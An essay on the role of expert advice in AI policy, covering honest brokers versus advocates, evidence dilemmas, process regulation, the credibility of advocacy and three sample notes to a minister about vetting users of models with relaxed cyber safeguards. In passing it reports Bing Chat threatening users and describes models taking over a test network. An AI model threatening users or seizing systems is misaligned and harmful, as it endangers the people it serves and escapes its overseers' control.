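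In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Roger Pielke names these approaches. A science arbiter answers factual questions for decision makers, as many advisory committees do. An honest broker sets out the available options and sometimes adds new ones. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome.

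Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and objects only to hiding it. A "stealth issue advocate" argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. An AI researcher would be one if they told a minister that "the science requires" a licensing system, because a finding alone can't settle whether to adopt one.

An expert's right role depends on the situation. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. Nearly everyone wants to survive a tornado, so information about its path almost settles what to do. Facts alone can't settle abortion policy because people disagree about values. AI policy includes both kinds of problem. A hospital that learns of a security flaw in its software mainly needs to know how to fix it, but a parliament considering a ban on superintelligent AI faces deep uncertainty and a conflict of values. In such cases,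 Pielke thinks experts have to choose between advocacy and honest brokering, according to *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society of researchers who study science.

Pielke thinks committees make the best honest brokers, since one person rarely knows every relevant field or sees past their own biases. A campaign group of three that offers a minister "all the options" will probably miss some. Brokers may be unnecessary when rival advocates already cover the full range of options. They are more useful when advocates are all arguing over one bill and nobody has worked out what an alternative would involve.

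### A report without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best-known attempt to present only the evidence. It makes no specific recommendations, and Bengio and colleagues state that its advisory panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, endorses no particular policy. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister who answered Alex Sobel's kill switch amendment, wrote one foreword. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote another, in which he stresses fair access to computing power and data. If the report had included a chapter in favour of licensing, one of the ministers might have declined to write a foreword.

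Many sections end with a passage on "challenges for policymakers" instead of recommendations. The passage on biology describes a choice between restricting openly available AI tools and supporting their development for beneficial research. For AI agents, one challenge is deciding who is liable for harm, especially when several agents interact and nobody can tell which one failed. For loss of control, the challenge is preparing for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are unusually unclear.

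These passages describe the decision an official faces but not the consequences of each choice. An honest broker would also estimate, for example, how many laboratories would lose a useful tool under a restriction and how much harder the restriction would make an attacker's work.

Leaving out recommendations doesn't remove judgement either. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain this openly, partly by pointing to a UN panel with a broader remit, but the choice still directs officials' attention. Pielke has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, of stealth advocacy for sneaking assumptions into its analysis, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice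 Be Disinterested?*

In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) went a little further in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. Although they call it "not a policy document", they sort the priorities under policy headings such as cyber misuse and child safety. They also argue that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, which is a recommendation, though a general one. Yoshua Bengio helped to lead both projects and also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. An expert can take different roles in different documents if each document makes the role clear.

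### Should policy wait for evidence?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues quoted an earlier version of the dilemma in their advice to California.

The argument for waiting is that a law based on a guess may burden harmless products, miss the real danger and be hard to repeal. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Several of them later wrote the *Science* article on evidence-based policy. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until the marginal risks of AI were understood. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that there are no past data for calibrating estimates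 of the risk from human-level AI.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all of them and replies that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a craft with a 28 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

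Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, while process regulation limits how they do it. For food companies, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A company wrongly covered by a registration rule has to do some extra paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban could force it to give up a product.

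By this test, California's SB 53 is mostly process regulation, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 also contained a substantive ban on dangerous releases. The vetting proposal combines the two. Keeping records of users is process, but the power to suspend access is substantive and needs better evidence.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that fifteen duties would be a heavy burden. They reply that the leading developers had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. This reply works better for OpenAI than for a small firm that has made no such promises. The second objection is that the information would lead to stricter laws later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that evidence-based policy is meant to work that way.

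Documents help only if someone can use them, and California keeps its incident reports confidential. The fifteen measures would partly address this problem, because the public would get redacted versions of the documents and courts could compare developers' practices.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. The *Science* group also wants governments to require disclosure and encourage testing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating the uncertainties and revising the rules as more evidence arrives. The remaining dispute is mainly about costly restrictions, and people's views on those again depend largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

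There is also some reason to distrust calls for evidence when they come from companies that would rather not be regulated. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen researchers had business ties that their 2024 article didn't disclose. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government notices about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's demands for evidence-based policy, which they say may be a delaying tactic.

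A count of citations doesn't measure quality, though. One company's unpublished test result could be more useful to a regulator than ten links to websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited about two thirds more sources than individual businesses did. The count also doesn't show who was a broker and who was an advocate, because Tran and colleagues didn't record which policies each comment supported.

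### Overstated science and hidden values

Policymakers can mistake confidence in a finding for confidence in the recommendation based on it. Suppose an adviser is 95 per cent sure that certain models can take over a hardened network. The adviser is 80 per cent sure that, if they can, compulsory vetting would keep most criminals away from them, and 90 per cent sure that, if vetting works, the benefits would exceed the costs. The chance that all three hold is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent. A minister who heard only the first figure would think the case for vetting much stronger than it is. Giving a figure for each step avoids this and shows where the adviser is least sure, which here is whether vetting would work.

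Other fields have standard ways to express confidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC uses fixed terms for ranges of probability. For the IPCC, "likely" means at least 66 per cent. Health officials use GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. A strong recommendation can therefore rest on weak evidence, for instance when the measure is cheap and the harm it might prevent is severe. AI policy has no agreed scale, so it is clearer to give a number and call it a judgement. Nobody has checked how often AI advisers are right when they say "70 per cent".

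Critics also object that recommendations hide value judgements, but a simple calculation can reveal them. Suppose compulsory vetting would cost £10 million a year, mostly through delays to security teams, and a successful attack would cost £500 million. Vetting is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 10 ÷ 500, or 2 percentage points. An adviser who expects a reduction of 3 points would recommend it. A minister might accept that estimate but think the delays matter twice as much as their cost in money, perhaps because some of the teams protect hospitals. This minister would require a reduction of 4 points and so would reject vetting. The adviser and minister agree about the science, so another test of the models wouldn't help. If the adviser states the weight given to delays, the minister can substitute a different one.

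A group of experts can deal with its own disagreements in the same way. Bommasani explains that IPCC authors try to reach agreement through discussion instead of a vote. If they can't, their report may set out rival interpretations and attach comments from dissenting authors or reviewers. It helps a minister to know whether a dissenter doubts the facts or weighs them differently, because more research may resolve a doubt about facts, but ministers have to settle a conflict of values themselves. Opponents will quote the dissent, but insisting on unanimity tends to make the wording vaguer.

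### Recommendations that date quickly

Reports that contain only evidence also go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished the AI Security Institute's easier test network, which takes a person about 20 hours. The comparison is loose, because the tasks were different and the model usually failed, but a minister who planned the year around the February figure would have underestimated the danger.

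A recommendation can include an end date or a review date for the rule it proposes. A rule with an end date lapses unless Parliament renews it, so a busy or divided Parliament can end it by doing nothing. A rule with a review date continues until someone changes it. People who mainly fear a useless burden will prefer an end date, and those who mainly fear a catastrophe will prefer a review date.

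Conditional recommendations, such as the if-then rules the *Science* group pointed to, need someone to watch for the trigger and enough time to act after it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If Parliament started work on a law only after a frontier model showed a dangerous ability, and the law took a year to pass, downloadable models might have that ability before the law took effect.

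It would be faster to pass the law now and leave its duties dormant until a test triggers them. But that asks more of legislators at the start, and a sceptic who would have signed a statement of intent may refuse to create the power. The trigger must also be chosen carefully, since a duty triggered by the first takeover of Zero Energy would have applied from the start.

### Does advocacy cost credibility?

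Most of the evidence concerns climate scientists and the general public. In a study of 1,235 Americans, John Kotcher and colleagues found that a fictional climate scientist could usually call for particular policies without losing credibility, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports that only one of the six statements they tested hurt the scientist's credibility, and it supported nuclear power, a more controversial subject.

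van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, randomly gave 996 Dutch adults a neutral or an advocating text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more caring. People who worried less about climate change responded less favourably to the advocacy than those who worried more. The advocating text was also more personal, since the fictional professor mentioned removing his own tiles, so the recommendation may not explain the whole effect. It didn't make more readers feel called to act.

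Gardens are an uncontroversial subject, whereas recommendations about AI usually involve regulation. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to the AI case. Climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns. Those who recommended regulation and mandates gained none, but they were no less credible than scientists who gave only information. Here too, the difference may come from how much the scientists asked for, not how precisely they worded it.

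Protest seems to damage experts' credibility more than advice does. In experiments with 491 and 636 Americans, Thürmer and colleagues found that people considered activist scientists slightly less competent and more hypocritical than others. Civil disobedience also reduced trust in the scientist's field. Party politics carries a risk too. *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds* (2024) reports on an experiment with 1,700 Americans in which Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found that academics can lose public trust by expressing political views on social media. An AI researcher who recommends an audit rule probably risks less public trust than one who campaigns for a party or blocks the entrance to a laboratory.

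*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries a majority thought scientists should engage more in policymaking. In a US survey cited by Thürmer and colleagues, 67 per cent of Democrats but only 35 per cent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

None of these studies tested officials, who may meet the same adviser many times and can check whether earlier advice was sound. Experts also have to consider their reputation among colleagues. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats this as a separate concern because other scientists may doubt an advocate's objectivity even if the public doesn't.

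Stating their role at the start may be the best way for experts to protect trust. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research in which a persuasive tone reduced trust because people had expected neutral information. When the scientists were open about their motives, trust did not fall.

### One recommendation written three ways

The following notes to the minister responsible for AI are invented, and all use the Zero Energy result. The first gives only the evidence:

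> In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a small, hardened test network in all 12 runs. Its cyber safeguards were off, it had some internal access, and no security team was defending the network. We are very confident in this result but have little confidence that it would carry over to a well-defended company, because we know of no published test of that. OpenAI vets the users of versions with relaxed safeguards, but we have found no evidence on how many criminals this vetting keeps out.

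The minister can't refuse this note, but nobody could later check whether the minister had acted on it. It suits a testing body that needs the trust of developers and of ministers from any party. In a University of Colorado Boulder (2023) podcast, Pielke says that policymakers sometimes want to hear what they could do, and a second note could tell them:

> You could leave vetting to developers, which costs the government nothing but lets developers stop at any time. You could require vetting by law, which would bind every developer of a covered model but delay some security teams and require inspectors. Or you could ban versions with relaxed safeguards outside government, which would keep more criminals from using them but also shut out most defenders. None of these measures would control a model that anyone can download.

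How moderate an option looks depends on what else is on the list. Compulsory vetting seems moderate here because it falls between doing nothing and a ban. If the writer replaced the ban with a voluntary code, vetting would become the strictest option. One safeguard is to ask people who disagree with the writer to add options.

The third note recommends a single course:

> We recommend that you introduce a bill by 30 June 2027 requiring developers to vet anyone who receives a covered model with relaxed safeguards. We are 95 per cent confident that such models can take over a small, hardened network that nobody is defending. We think a vetting law is about 70 per cent likely to do more good than harm. In judging this, we gave more weight to a rare, severe attack than to frequent short delays for security teams. The duty should lapse at the end of 2029 unless Parliament renews it. If a model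 that anyone can download takes over Zero Energy before then, you should report to Parliament within 60 days on whether vetting is still useful. One of our five members accepts the finding but would keep vetting voluntary, because criminals could buy access from vetted users.

This note gives the minister the most to dispute, including a dissent that opponents can quote. The minister can also accept the finding but reject the judgement, or keep the bill but change the end date. A group that expects a refusal could send the options first and offer to say which one it would choose. If the minister asks, the group can send the third note in reply.
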